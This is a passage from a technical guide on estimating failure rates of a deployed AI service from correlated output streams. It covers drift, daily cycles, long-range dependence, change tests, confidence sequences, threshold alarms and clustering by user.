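If the threshold referred to the long-run rate instead, clustering would still matter little as long as f(τ − 1) was far below 1. Suppose failures occur in bursts of five and the operator grades a random 1% of traffic. About one burst in twenty then contributes a hit, and rarely more than one, so the miss probability rises only from 0.50% to about 0.56%. But a campaign with a thousand failures would contribute about ten hits to the same 1% sample, so a single campaign could determine whether the audit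 found the failure.

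## Drift, daily cycles and model updates

All the intervals so far assume that the failure probability p stays constant throughout the stream. On a live service, p rarely stays constant for long, because operators change models and system prompts, the mix of users changes, and people send different requests in the evening than during office hours. The spread among the batch means then reflects changes in p as well as chance.

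### A shift halfway through the window

Suppose the failure rate is p − d/2 in the first half of a window and p + d/2 in the second. The running failure rate is then close to p, and each batch mean differs from it by d/2 as well as by its random error. Squaring adds d²/4 to the average squared deviation. Since σ̂² is m times the sample variance of the batch means, the shift adds about

m d²/4

to the estimated long-run variance. The running example has a σ² of about 0.019. If its rate rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015 halfway through the million outputs, then d is 0.001, and with batches of 50,000 the shift adds 0.0125, or about 66%. (Dividing by b − 1 instead of b raises this to 69%.) The average half-width grows from 0.00028 to about 0.00037.

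The same result follows from the autocovariances. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove that breaks in the mean raise the estimated autocovariances at all lags by the same constant. For a shift of d halfway through the window, the constant is d²/4. Overlapping batches give the lags weights that add up to about m, so the shift adds about m d²/4 to the variance estimate. Chan (2021), in *Optimal Difference-based Variance Estimators in Time Series*, gives the general rule that a changing rate adds m times its variance over the window. A shift a tenth of the way through adds 0.09 m d², and a steady rise of d across the whole window adds m d²/12.

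Because the extra term is proportional to m, the estimate of τ keeps rising with the batch length.

| Batch length | Average estimate of τ, constant rate | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| 10,000 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| 50,000 | 19.0 | 32.2 |
| 100,000 | 19.0 | 46.8 |

Long batches guard against long bursts, but they are also the most sensitive to drift. A plot of σ̂² that rises with batch length isn't enough to diagnose drift, because the curve for interleaved users also rose at long batch lengths, and in that case the long batches gave the right estimate.

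### An average of two regimes

With the shift, the interval in the running example runs from about 0.00063 to 0.00137, which excludes both the old rate of 0.0005 and the new rate of 0.0015. Such an interval contains the average of the two rates about 99% of the time, because the actual standard error of p̂ around that average is still only 0.00014. But few if any decisions seem to depend on this average. Of the three targets distinguished earlier, the realised rate needs no interval if the grader reads everything, and a forecast for tomorrow should start from 0.0015. The operator would learn much more from two separate intervals, roughly 0.0005 ± 0.0003 and 0.0015 ± 0.0005.

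More data does not fix the pooled interval. If both regimes lasted a hundred times longer and the operator kept 20 batches, the half-width would still be about 0.24d.

The pooled interval can also be too narrow, if shifts are a recurring feature of the service. Suppose the rate keeps switching at random between 0.0005 and 0.0015 and stays at each level for L outputs on average. The switching adds (d²/4)e^(−2k/L) to the autocovariance at lag k, and the sum of these terms adds Ld²/4 to the true long-run variance. With L = 500,000 that is 0.125, ten times what batches of 50,000 pick up from a single shift. An interval for the long-run mean over many such switches would have to be about twice as wide as the pooled one. So the same million outputs can give an interval that is too wide or too narrow, depending on whether the shift was a single event or one of many, and a window with one shift in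 it cannot show which. The operator has to decide from knowledge of the service. (Some confidence sequences, including those of Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, avoid the question by targeting the running average of a changing rate.)

### Daily and weekly cycles

A regular cycle is easier to deal with, because the operator knows when it will repeat. Both how much people use AI services and what they ask depend strongly on the time of day. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used the study assistant Syntea least between about 2:00 and 5:00 and most around 11:00, and that Tuesday was the busiest day. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that use depended on the time and the type of device. According to GeekWire (2025),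 work and technical questions dominated on desktop computers during business hours, while health was the leading topic on phones at every hour. These sources don't measure failures, but a changing mix of requests can change the overall failure rate, as the first section noted.

The model's own performance may also vary with the time of day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no overall trend, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a swing of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that providers may take shortcuts that lower quality when their servers are busy. The size of the effect is uncertain because each average of ten answers has a standard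 error of about 0.08, and selecting the peaks that stood out from this noise tends to exaggerate their size. The study also covered only one problem and one model.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day at an even pace, and its failure rate follows a smooth daily wave between 0.0005 and 0.0015. The stream otherwise matches the running example. The wave inflates the estimate of σ² as follows.

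| Batch length | Added to σ² by the daily cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27% |
| 4 hours | 100% |
| 8 hours | 150% |
| 24 hours | 0% |

With hourly batches, the daily cycle adds to the estimated noise, even though it cancels out in an average over whole days because every day contains the same share of mornings and nights. The resulting error grows as the batches lengthen to about nine hours, then shrinks, and disappears when each batch covers a full day.

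The window should also be a whole number of days. In this example, a 36-hour window can include the high half of the wave twice and the low half once. That biases the average upward by about 0.0001, or a tenth of the rate, and dividing the window into different batches doesn't correct this.

Switching from hourly to daily batches reduces the number of batches in two weeks from 336 to 14, so the degrees of freedom fall from 335 to 13 and the multiplier rises from 1.97 to 2.16. On average, the interval is about 8% wider than hourly batches would give if there were no daily cycle, and its half-width varies from one fortnight to the next with a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean. This seems a small loss of precision in exchange for removing the cycle.

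Weekly cycles are more expensive to remove. Two weekly batches leave one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7, and it takes 14 weeks to get back to 13 degrees of freedom. A cheaper method is to compare each weekday with the same weekday a week later. If D₁ to D₇ are the seven differences in failure rate and traffic is similar each day, the standard error of the two-week average is

√(D₁² + … + D₇²) / 14

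with seven degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.36. The difference between two Mondays contains no regular weekly pattern. It does contain any change between the two weeks, and the method assumes that different days are nearly independent.

Calendar batches remove only variation that repeats exactly in every batch. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025), a post about the Copilot study, mentions a spike in questions around Valentine's Day, which no batch shorter than a year would average out. Daily batches are also very sensitive to drift because they are long. In the two-week example, a rise in the failure rate from 0.0009 to 0.0011 after the first week would add 53% to the estimated σ².

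### Variation within a deployment

OpenAI's data suggest that failure rates change even while the same model stays deployed. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehaviour rates within each GPT-5-series model's deployment with the changes between one model and its successor. The median variation across categories was larger within deployments than between them. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models. For example, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1.

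The comparison has two weaknesses. The team cautions that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Sampling error also adds to the weekly variation. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At that size, a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 produces one or two failures in a typical week, so its weekly rate can easily double or fall to zero by chance. The team dropped weeks with less than half the median sample size, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. It also left out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of that model's deployment.

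Even so, a deployment is not necessarily stationary just because the model's name stayed the same. Prompt changes may account for much of the movement, but they still change the failure rate. Williams and colleagues also list world events, new tools, changes in privacy settings and seasonal habits as reasons why usage shifts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that trends across Bing Copilot's users reflected differences between people who had started at different times, not changes in how individuals used the service. A failure rate could likewise drift as the mix of users changes, even if no user or model behaves differently.

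### Long-range dependence

The observed failure rate can also wander slowly when nothing has changed. In a stationary process with long-range dependence, the average converges more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate. The autocovariances shrink as the lag grows, but their sum is infinite, so there is no finite σ² to estimate.

If the autocovariance at lag k falls in proportion to k^(−0.4), the standard error of the mean shrinks as n^(−0.2) instead of n^(−0.5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. Longer batches do not help, because the correlation between neighbouring batch means stays at about 0.52. Under a normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval from 20 batches would contain the true rate only about half the time.

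Long-range dependence is hard to distinguish from a change in mean. With short-range dependence and a constant rate, the estimated autocovariances fall to about zero at long lags. Casini and colleagues show that if the rate shifts, the estimates instead level off at a positive constant, much as they would if the stream had a very long memory. Hurst described apparent long memory in 1951. Later work showed that a trend in short-memory data can produce the same effect, according to Gerstenberger's *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean* (2018).

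In 2006, Berkes and co-authors proposed a test that starts by assuming the series has a single shift. It finds the most likely position of the shift, cuts the series there, and checks each part for further changes. If there was only one shift, both parts should look stable. If the series has long memory, it keeps wandering after the cut, so at least one part should show further changes.

The test needs a lot of data. In Gerstenberger's simulations with strong long-range dependence, a version that used linearly weighted autocovariances detected it in 8% of series of 1,000 observations and 61% of series of 5,000. Estimating the variance from non-overlapping batches gave a better balance between detection and false alarms. Gerstenberger's own version, based on ranks, is less sensitive to outliers, but its theory assumes a continuous distribution, which 0/1 labels don't have. Characiejus, Kokoszka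 and Meng (2024), in *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series*, extend the theory behind a test of this kind to a broad class of nonlinear series. On a live service, a rejection could still come from either long-range dependence or two or three model updates, which also violate the assumption of a single shift.

The distinction matters mainly when the operator decides whether to discard old data. After a real shift, discarding it gives a better estimate of the current rate. If the process is only wandering, discarding old data loses information about the long-run mean, and the apparent new level won't last.

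### Restarting at known updates

When the operator knows that something changed, the simplest response is to start a new interval. This separates the data from before and after the change so the two can be compared directly. In the shifted example, the failure rates in the two halves differ by 0.001 with a standard error of about 0.00028, which is strong evidence of a change.

Restarting the estimate after each update leaves a long period with little information. After 50,000 outputs at a failure rate of 0.001, the running example contains about five bursts of failures, and the standard error is 62% of the rate. An operator who edits the system prompt every few days may never collect enough batches. Reusing τ from before the update gives an interval sooner, but a new model may change the size of the bursts as well as the rate, for instance if it resists a jailbreak that used to work repeatedly.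 A gradual rollout has no single starting point, and changes among users or in a supplier's software may not appear in any log.

### Shortening the window

A shorter window reduces the effect of unrecorded changes. If the rate rises steadily and the operator always uses 20 batches, halving the window halves both the batch length and the total rise, so the drift adds an eighth as much to σ̂². Williams and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their weekly rates, that forecasts might improve if they used only the most recent traffic.

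But halving the window also makes the correct interval about 40% wider, and the shorter batches may no longer span the longest bursts. If users return over several days and the failure rate changes noticeably within a week, no window is both short enough to limit drift and long enough for its batches to span the bursts.

Casini and colleagues study a compromise that keeps the long window but estimates the autocovariances in short overlapping stretches, measuring deviations from each stretch's own mean. Averaging over the stretches largely removes the effect of shifts, but it also removes any real dependence that lasts longer than a stretch, so the operator still has to know roughly how long bursts last.

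### Testing for a change before pooling

The third option is to pool the data only if a test finds no change. A standard choice is the CUSUM test, which tracks the running total of Xₜ − p̂. This total starts and ends at zero. If the failure rate shifts halfway through the window, the total drifts away from zero in the first half and returns in the second. The test divides the largest distance from zero by σ̂√n and, at the 5% level, reports a change if the result exceeds 1.358.

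The test's weak point is that it measures the shift against σ̂, which the shift itself inflates. In the running example, the test would detect a shift from 0.0005 to 0.0015 halfway through about 91% of the time if the operator knew σ². If the operator instead estimates σ² from 20 ordinary batches, the shift inflates the estimate by 69%, and the detection rate drops to about 69%. With only eight batches, the statistic approaches 1.32 as the shift grows, so the test would miss even an enormous shift. Chan shows that with a standard estimator, larger shifts can even be less likely to be detected, for instance when the rate rises and later returns to its old level.

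A better yardstick compares each batch only with its neighbour:

σ̂² = m/[2(b − 1)] × [(Y₂ − Y₁)² + (Y₃ − Y₂)² + … + (Y_b − Y_{b−1})²]

A single shift between two batches now affects one difference out of 19 and adds about 7% instead of 69%, which brings the detection rate back to about 90%. When the rate is constant, however, the estimate has a standard deviation of 39% instead of 32%. Chan's preferred versions combine stretches that are further apart, which reduces the distortion from correlation between neighbours. In 1,000 simulated series with four shifts, *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* (2023) found a mean squared error of 276 for a difference-based estimate and 974 for one based on ordinary residuals. One of Chan's estimators suits a live dashboard particularly well because, according to *Difference-Based High-Dimensional Long-Run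 Covariance Matrix Estimation for Mean-shift Time Series* (2026), it needs only one pass through the data and doesn't have to locate the shifts.

Even with the right σ², passing the test is weak evidence that the rate was constant. If the rate rises from 0.0008 to 0.0012 halfway through the million outputs, the test detects the change only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the operator pools data from two different rates because the test passed. A regular daily cycle or a long-memory process can cause the test to reject even though there is no new level to restart from.

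## Intervals that are read continuously

A 95% interval has 95% coverage when it is read at a single time chosen before the data arrive. A dashboard shows a new interval every hour, and people watching it tend to act on whichever one looks alarming. Even if the failure rate never changes and the operator knows σ² exactly, the chance that at least one displayed interval misses the true rate grows with each new interval.

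### How misses accumulate

Suppose a dashboard shows the running failure rate since launch with a correct 95% interval, starting after the first hour. Suppose also that traffic is even and that an hour is long enough for hourly failure rates to be nearly independent and normal. The figures below use the normal approximation.

| Time since launch | Hourly readings | Chance that at least one interval has missed |
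|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 5% |
| 1 day | 24 | 26% |
| 1 week | 168 | 41% |
| 30 days | 720 | 51% |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 65% |

At any given hour the chance of a miss is still 5%. Readings share most of their data, so misses come in long runs and the chance of at least one miss grows slowly. But each tenfold increase in the length of the stream brings mostly new data. In the long run, each such increase multiplies the chance of no miss so far by about 0.74, so that chance falls to zero. This also follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, because the distance between p̂ and p, measured in standard errors, repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln n), which eventually exceeds 1.96 or any other fixed multiplier.

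Misses accumulate faster if the dashboard starts over each day. If the days are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 daily intervals misses the true failure rate is 79%.

Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, measured how repeated looks affect coverage on correlated data. They simulated 2,000 normally distributed series with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and computed ordinary batch-means intervals every 500 observations, from 1,000 to 50,000. Only 61.7% of the series had the true mean inside every interval. The figure for independent data was 60.7%, so the low coverage came almost entirely from the repeated looks.

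### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An operator may plan to read only one interval but choose when to read it based on the data, for example by grading outputs until the interval is narrower than ±0.0002. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Stochastic Simulations*, give two conditions under which such a rule has the right coverage as the target width shrinks. The estimate must satisfy a functional central limit theorem, and the variance estimate must converge to σ² with probability one.

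The second condition, convergence with probability one, means that large errors eventually stop. Ordinary consistency is weaker. It requires a bad estimate to become unlikely at any one time, but allows bad estimates to keep occurring at unpredictable times. Suppose σ̂² is accurate except at one random moment in each doubling of the stream, when it drops to nearly zero. The chance of a drop at any particular output tends to zero, so the estimator is consistent. But a narrow interval triggers the stopping rule, so it will stop at one of those drops.

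A fixed number of batches fails this condition because σ̂² keeps fluctuating however long the stream becomes, so the rule tends to stop when the estimate happens to be low. Glynn (2019), in *Sequential Stopping for Parallel Monte Carlo*, analyses this problem for b independent parallel simulations, with the standard error estimated from the spread of their results. For small target widths, the stopping time is nearly predictable if the variance estimate is consistent, but stays random if b is fixed. With b fixed, the standardised error at the stopping time follows a t distribution with b − 3 degrees of freedom, multiplied by √((b − 1)/(b − 3)).

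For b = 5, the usual multiplier of 2.78 therefore gives 81% coverage, and the correct multiplier is 6.1. For b = 20, the usual multiplier of 2.09 gives about 94%, and the correct one is 2.23. With three runs or fewer, the rule stops far too early, and no multiplier corrects it. These values do not carry over exactly to batches of a single stream, which behave differently from parallel runs. Dong and Glynn (2019) derive rescaled multipliers for a class of single-stream methods that do not estimate σ² consistently, in *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Confidence Interval Construction*.

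Rare failures add a simpler problem. Before the first failure, σ̂² is zero and the interval has no width, so the rule stops at once. Glynn describes a standard precaution of adding a small term to the variance estimate that shrinks as data accumulate. Requiring a minimum number of bursts before stopping would serve the same purpose.

These corrections apply only to a single stopping rule fixed in advance, so they do not cover an operator who watches the interval and stops, continues or raises an alarm for reasons that may change during monitoring.

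### A boundary for all times at once

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(p is in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

A confidence sequence has its stated coverage at all sample sizes n simultaneously, whereas an ordinary interval has it only at each n separately. The sequence's coverage therefore holds whenever the reader stops, for whatever reason. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct sequences with guarantees at every sample size, without a normal approximation. Their widths shrink nearly as fast as those of ordinary intervals. Ge and Liu know of no such exact sequences for general time series, where the long-run variance is defined as a limit.

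Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences*, introduced an approximate version of the confidence sequence, much as the usual normal interval approximates an exact one. Its intervals must have the same centres as those of a true confidence sequence, and the ratio of the widths must converge to 1 with probability one. In practice, the operator ignores the early readings, and the guarantee covers all the later ones together.

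The most common boundary comes from a betting argument. Let S be the number of failures after n outputs minus the expected number np, and treat S as Brownian motion with variance σ² per output. For any fixed λ, the quantity exp(λS − λ²σ²n/2) starts at 1 and has expected value 1 at every later time, like the fortune of someone placing fair bets. Averaging it over values of λ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation η/σ gives another fair fortune:

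M = (1 + nη²)^(−1/2) × exp(η²S² / [2σ²(1 + nη²)])

By Ville's inequality, a fair fortune that starts at 1 and cannot become negative has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With probability at least 95%, M therefore stays below 20 forever. Solving M < 20 for S and dividing by n gives the normal-mixture boundary. With x = nη² and an estimated σ̂, it is

p̂ ± (σ̂/√n) × √[(1 + 1/x) × ln((1 + x)/0.05²)]

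The square root on the right replaces 1.96. It is smallest at x = 8.2, where it equals 3.04, or 1.55 times the ordinary multiplier. Matching the width of an ordinary interval therefore takes 2.4 times as much data, even at the best moment. The operator sets that moment by choosing η, which must be fixed before the data arrive. Retuning η every hour to make the current interval as narrow as possible would invalidate the guarantee.

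For the running example, η² = 8.2/1,000,000 makes the sequence most efficient at a million outputs. The table gives half-widths for a known σ.

| Outputs | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00085 | 0.00167 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00027 | 0.00042 | 1.55 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000085 | 0.00014 | 1.66 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000027 | 0.000049 | 1.82 |

After a million outputs, the confidence sequence runs from 0.00058 to 0.00142, while the ordinary interval runs from 0.00073 to 0.00127. The ratio of the sequence's width to the interval's rises faster before the chosen time than after it, so an operator who is unsure when the interval will matter most should choose an early time.

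The multiplier eventually grows like √(ln n), which is faster than necessary. Ge and Liu also give a boundary that grows only like √(ln ln n), the slowest rate possible. But its multiplier is 4.3 at a million outputs, and in this example it becomes the narrower of the two only after nearly 300 billion outputs. Ge and Liu recommend the normal mixture in practice.

### Monitoring for a limited time

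Much of the extra width is needed only to keep the interval valid at times that monitoring will never reach. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) requires simultaneous coverage only between a start time and a fixed multiple of it. The interval can then keep the form p̂ ± cσ̂/√n, where the constant c depends only on that multiple. A Brownian motion approximation gives a c of about 2.5 if the stream doubles during monitoring, 2.8 if it grows tenfold and 3.1 if it grows a hundredfold.

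The running example would therefore need a multiplier of 2.8 from 100,000 to a million outputs. The resulting interval is about 26% narrower at 100,000 outputs than the confidence sequence tuned to a million, but only about 6% narrower at a million.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith also describe a version that saves most of the error allowance for the end. When the stream grows tenfold, its multiplier starts at about 7 and ends at about 2.24, only 14% above the ordinary one. This would suit an operator who has to report a rate at the end of a quarter and wants to watch for anything drastic before then. If the operator reads the interval only at a few planned times, group sequential methods from clinical trials give even narrower intervals. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found that these methods were more likely to detect an effect at some point, while continuous monitoring detected it sooner on average.

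In the paper's simulations of independent data, coverage over the window was almost exactly the intended level. The paper's theory applies to independent and martingale data. The constants depend only on Brownian motion, so they may also work for correlated traffic with a good estimate of σ², but the paper does not prove this.

### What martingale dependence means for traffic

Both Waudby-Smith and colleagues and Mathis and Waudby-Smith allow martingale dependence, which includes failures in bursts, but only for a different target. Before each output, the history of the stream implies some probability that the output will fail. The difference between the label and that probability is unpredictable from the history, whatever the dependence. This lets the martingale theory cover the running average of these conditional probabilities, which may change over time.

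In the running example, the conditional probability is about 0.9 just after a failure and 0.0001 otherwise, so its average over a long stream is almost exactly 0.0001 + 0.9p̂. On a day when chance produces 30% too many failures, this target is also 27% too high. An interval that follows it closely gives little information about the long-run mean p. The method suits experiments where earlier results influence later treatment assignments, because the conditional mean is often the quantity of interest there.

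The independent-data sequence gives an operator who wants to estimate p no protection against bursts. Kutta and Shao included it in their comparison. They read every method except the fixed-time one after each observation from 500 to 50,000, and obtained the following results for a correlation of 0.6.

| Method | All intervals cover | Interval at target width covers | Median observations to reach target width |
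|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time batch means, every 500 | 61.7% | 93.0% | 3,000 |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, independent-data version | 23.5% | 87.0% | 1,588 |
| Gnettner and Kirch, with batch means | 93.3% | 99.9% | 7,396 |
| Kutta and Shao, three-block | 94.8% | 100% | 13,177 |
| Kutta and Shao, forward | 94.3% | 99.9% | 14,689 |

The variance inflation factor in this series is 4, so the confidence sequence that assumes independent data is half as wide as it should be. It did worse than the ordinary interval with the right variance, partly because it was read far more often. A time-uniform boundary corrects for repeated looks but not for a wrong σ².

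### Sequences with an estimated long-run variance

*A new and flexible class of sharp asymptotic time-uniform confidence sequences* (Gnettner and Kirch, 2025) is the source of the third method in the table. Its sequences are sharp, meaning their simultaneous coverage approaches 95% rather than just staying above it. For correlated data, Gnettner and Kirch combine a boundary with an estimate of σ² that converges with probability one. Kutta and Shao used ordinary batches of about √n observations for this estimate. The coverage was 93.3%, slightly below its target, and the median time to reach the target width was about two and a half times that of the fixed-time method. The theory for time series assumes a stationary stream.

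Ge and Liu extend the normal-mixture boundary to streams whose variance and dependence change over time. They do this by showing that, under certain conditions, the running total of such a stream stays close to a Brownian motion forever, with an error much smaller than √n.

- The effect of a random disturbance on later outputs fades fast enough. The total effect remaining after i outputs must shrink faster than 1/i, which excludes long-range dependence.
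- The variance of the running total grows in proportion to n.
- The relative error of σ̂² shrinks faster than 1/ln n, with probability one.

They prove that the linearly weighted estimate, which is nearly the same as overlapping batch means, can meet the last condition, provided the batch length grows with the stream but more slowly than √n. The cube-root rule meets this requirement, but a batch length of one twentieth of the stream grows too fast. The requirement conflicts with the advice to use a few long batches when the dependence is hard to see. An operator could multiply a slowly growing length by a large constant, but the theorem does not determine how large the constant needs to be.

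When the failure probability changes over time, Ge and Liu target its running average. The changes must fade enough that the average squared distance between the individual probabilities and their running average shrinks to zero faster than the batch length grows, with some margin. A single break at a fixed time can eventually meet this condition, because the period before it makes up an ever smaller share of the stream, but a steady trend or a regular daily cycle cannot. For a daily cycle, the operator can treat each day's total as one observation, and the sequence then updates once a day.

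They also found a flaw in the original definition of an asymptotic confidence sequence. It requires the ratio of the widths to tend to 1, but this does not guarantee coverage. Their counterexample uses independent normal data and two boundaries for the running total:

√(n(2 ln ln n + 4 ln ln ln n)) and √(n(2 ln ln n + 2 ln ln ln n))

The larger boundary, with a suitable constant added, gives a valid 95% confidence sequence. The ratio of the two boundaries tends to 1, so the smaller one satisfies the original definition. But however late monitoring starts, the running total will cross the smaller boundary with probability one, so its simultaneous coverage is zero. Ge and Liu therefore also require the approximate interval to eventually contain the exact one. The normal mixture meets this requirement under the conditions above, and the boundary used in practice stays the same.

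Coverage after a late enough start is also too weak a criterion. A sequence with only 50% coverage over all times can reach nearly 100% for someone who starts reading late, because its boundary keeps widening relative to the standard error. The definition therefore still has to refer to a true 95% sequence.

Ge and Liu simulated nominal 90% confidence sequences on four kinds of correlated series, each 5,000 observations long. With the exact variance, the boundary worked well. For the two moderately dependent series, the approximation became adequate after about 50 observations. The choice among four weighting schemes for σ̂² made little difference.

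These results are less reassuring for bursty failures than they look. One of the series had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and hence an inflation factor of 19, like the running example. The cube-root rule gives this series a batch length of 17 at the end of the simulation. Batches of that length recover only 54% of σ² on average, which makes the interval 27% too narrow. Also, none of the series consisted of rare 0/1 labels. Fifty outputs from the running example usually contain no failures, so it seems safer to measure the early period in bursts of failures rather than in outputs. When a stream is long enough to contain ten bursts on average, random variation in their number and lengths gives σ̂² a relative error of about 75%, compared with about 24% when it is long enough to contain a hundred.

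### Sequences that avoid estimating the variance

Kutta and Shao's own methods divide the error in p̂ by a random quantity proportional to σ, so σ cancels, much as it does in a t interval from a fixed number of batches. They calibrate the multiplier by simulating Brownian motion over the whole period after an initial burn-in, which accounts for fluctuations in both the divisor and p̂.

The "forward" version computes its divisor only from past values of the running failure rate. It needs only a few running sums, but over an unlimited period the divisor can become arbitrarily small, so the boundary has to grow slightly faster than the optimal rate. The "three-block" version uses overlapping batches whose length stays fixed after the burn-in. It averages over more batches as the stream grows, which makes the divisor steadier. Kutta and Shao recommend a batch length of a quarter of the burn-in.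 If the batches are as long as the whole burn-in, the interval can at first widen as data arrive.

In the comparison above, both versions came closer to 95% simultaneous coverage than the method that estimates σ². The three-block version needed 1.8 times as many observations to reach the target width. Kutta and Shao regard the mean as a favourable case for estimating σ² directly, and developed their approach mainly for quantities such as quantiles. For a failure rate, the extra width protects against an unstable variance estimate, but analysts still need to know how long dependence lasts. With 1,000 interleaved users, batches of 100,000 would require a burn-in of 400,000 outputs, and shorter batches would again miss much of the variance.

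The theory assumes a stationary stream whose dependence fades geometrically. A lasting change in the failure rate therefore falls outside it.

### Sequences that count users

If the log identifies users, the operator does not have to choose a batch length. Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes*, constructs confidence sequences for data that arrive in independent clusters, such as all the sessions of one user. Outputs within a cluster may depend on each other in any way. The method combines a mixture boundary with the cluster-robust standard errors that regression software commonly reports, and uses the number of clusters as the sample size. It also gives simultaneous intervals for several outcomes, so a dashboard could track several types of failure from the same users.

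The interval can update only when a cluster is complete. This works for conversations, which end, but a regular user may keep returning indefinitely. Splitting such a user's history into weeks gives clusters that can be completed, but successive weeks from the same person are probably dependent. Short conversations finish first, so if long ones fail more often, the early running rate will be too low.

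A jailbreak that spreads online violates the assumption of independent clusters. Lindon's guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies to someone who starts reading the intervals late enough. The confidence sequence estimates a fixed population value, so it does not track a failure rate that drifts.

The next table compares the assumptions of the asymptotic methods.

| Method | Dependence | Early period | Changing failure rate |
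|---|---|---|---|
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues | Independent or martingale | Large enough for the normal approximation | Covers a running average, conditional on the past for martingale data |
| Mathis and Waudby-Smith | Independent or martingale | Fixed start, large enough for the approximation | Same kind of running average |
| Gnettner and Kirch | Fading, in a stationary stream | Large enough for the approximation and for σ̂² | Not allowed |
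| Ge and Liu | Fading, and may itself change | Large enough for the approximation and for σ̂² | Covers a running average if changes fade |
| Kutta and Shao | Fading geometrically, in a stationary stream | Fixed burn-in, much longer than the dependence | Not allowed |
| Lindon | Any within a cluster, none between clusters | Enough complete clusters | Fixed population value |

### Threshold alarms

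An operator can use a confidence sequence as an alarm by setting a threshold for the highest acceptable failure rate and acting once the lower end of the interval exceeds it. If the true rate stays at or below the threshold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, apart from approximation error. For a symmetric interval, the chance is about half that, because only misses on one side trigger the alarm. These limits hold whether the operator checks every second or once a month, and even if they keep watching after the alarm nearly triggers.

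Suppose the threshold is 0.001, the true rate is 0.0015 from the start, and failures are as bursty as in the running example. The lower end of the continuously read interval typically passes the threshold after about 1.05 million outputs. An ordinary interval read at a single planned time would need about 440,000.

Detection is much slower if the rate rises after a long stable period, because the running average still contains all the old data. Suppose the rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 after ten million outputs and the threshold is 0.0015. A sequence that began at launch would typically raise the alarm about 16 million outputs after the increase, compared with about 1.4 million for a sequence that began when the rate changed.

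The operator can therefore start a new sequence after each model update and also at regular intervals, keeping the older ones running. This produces more false alarms. If each sequence has a 2.5% chance of ever raising one and a new sequence starts every week, then on average about 1.3 of the sequences started each year will eventually raise a false alarm. To keep the total chance below 5% forever, the operator would have to give later sequences smaller and smaller error allowances, which makes them slower to raise an alarm. The better choice depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm.

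These alarms track what the grader marks as failures. Prediction-powered inference can make them track the true failure rate instead, by correcting the grader's average using its disagreements with human labels on a sample. The anytime-valid version replaces the usual fixed-time interval with a confidence sequence for this correction, so the corrected interval stays valid as labels arrive. The alarm sounds when the lower end of the corrected interval exceeds the threshold.

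The method works with any suitable confidence sequence, and the choice of sequence determines whether the alarm allows for dependence. A sequence for independent data requires the reviewed outputs to be effectively independent. That is plausible for the long-run rate if people review a small random sample and the dependence is moderate, but not if they review whole conversations or every output from an hour that looked suspicious. The operator could treat whole conversations as clusters in Lindon's method, and for consecutive outputs could use Ge and Liu's sequence for the differences between the labels. Reviewing only the suspicious hours would still bias the correction, whichever sequence the operator used.

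## Other corrections and how often each interval covers the truth

An operator who reads the interval once, at a time fixed in advance, doesn't need the extra width of a confidence sequence and can choose among several alternatives to batch means. These methods differ mainly in which outputs they treat as related. The estimated covariances of all pairs of outputs add up to zero, so weighting every pair equally would give a variance estimate of zero. Each method therefore gives full weight to some pairs and little or none to the rest.

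### Clustering by user

Suppose the log identifies users. If user u has Nᵤ outputs and Fᵤ failures, then Rᵤ = Fᵤ − p̂Nᵤ is the number of failures above or below what the overall rate predicts. With C users, the clustered standard error is

SE = √[C/(C − 1) × (R₁² + … + R_C²)] / n

This is the ratio formula for clock-time batches, with users in place of hours. Squaring Rᵤ produces a term for every pair of user u's outputs, however far apart in the stream, so the formula accounts for a person who returns three weeks later with the same jailbreak. It assumes that different users are independent.

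With 1,000 interleaved users and a million outputs, clustering by user gives an average τ of 18.8, close to the true 19, while twenty batches of 50,000 outputs give 15.2. Clustering by user also means the operator doesn't have to choose a batch length, which was the main difficulty with that stream.

When failures are rare, Rᵤ nearly equals Fᵤ for any user with failures, and the standard error is about √(F₁² + … + F_C²)/n. This gives the same inflation factor as the burst formula when each user's failures are treated as one burst. A program has to store two counts per user to keep the estimate current. Each new failure from a user who already has F failures adds 2F + 1 to the sum of squares.

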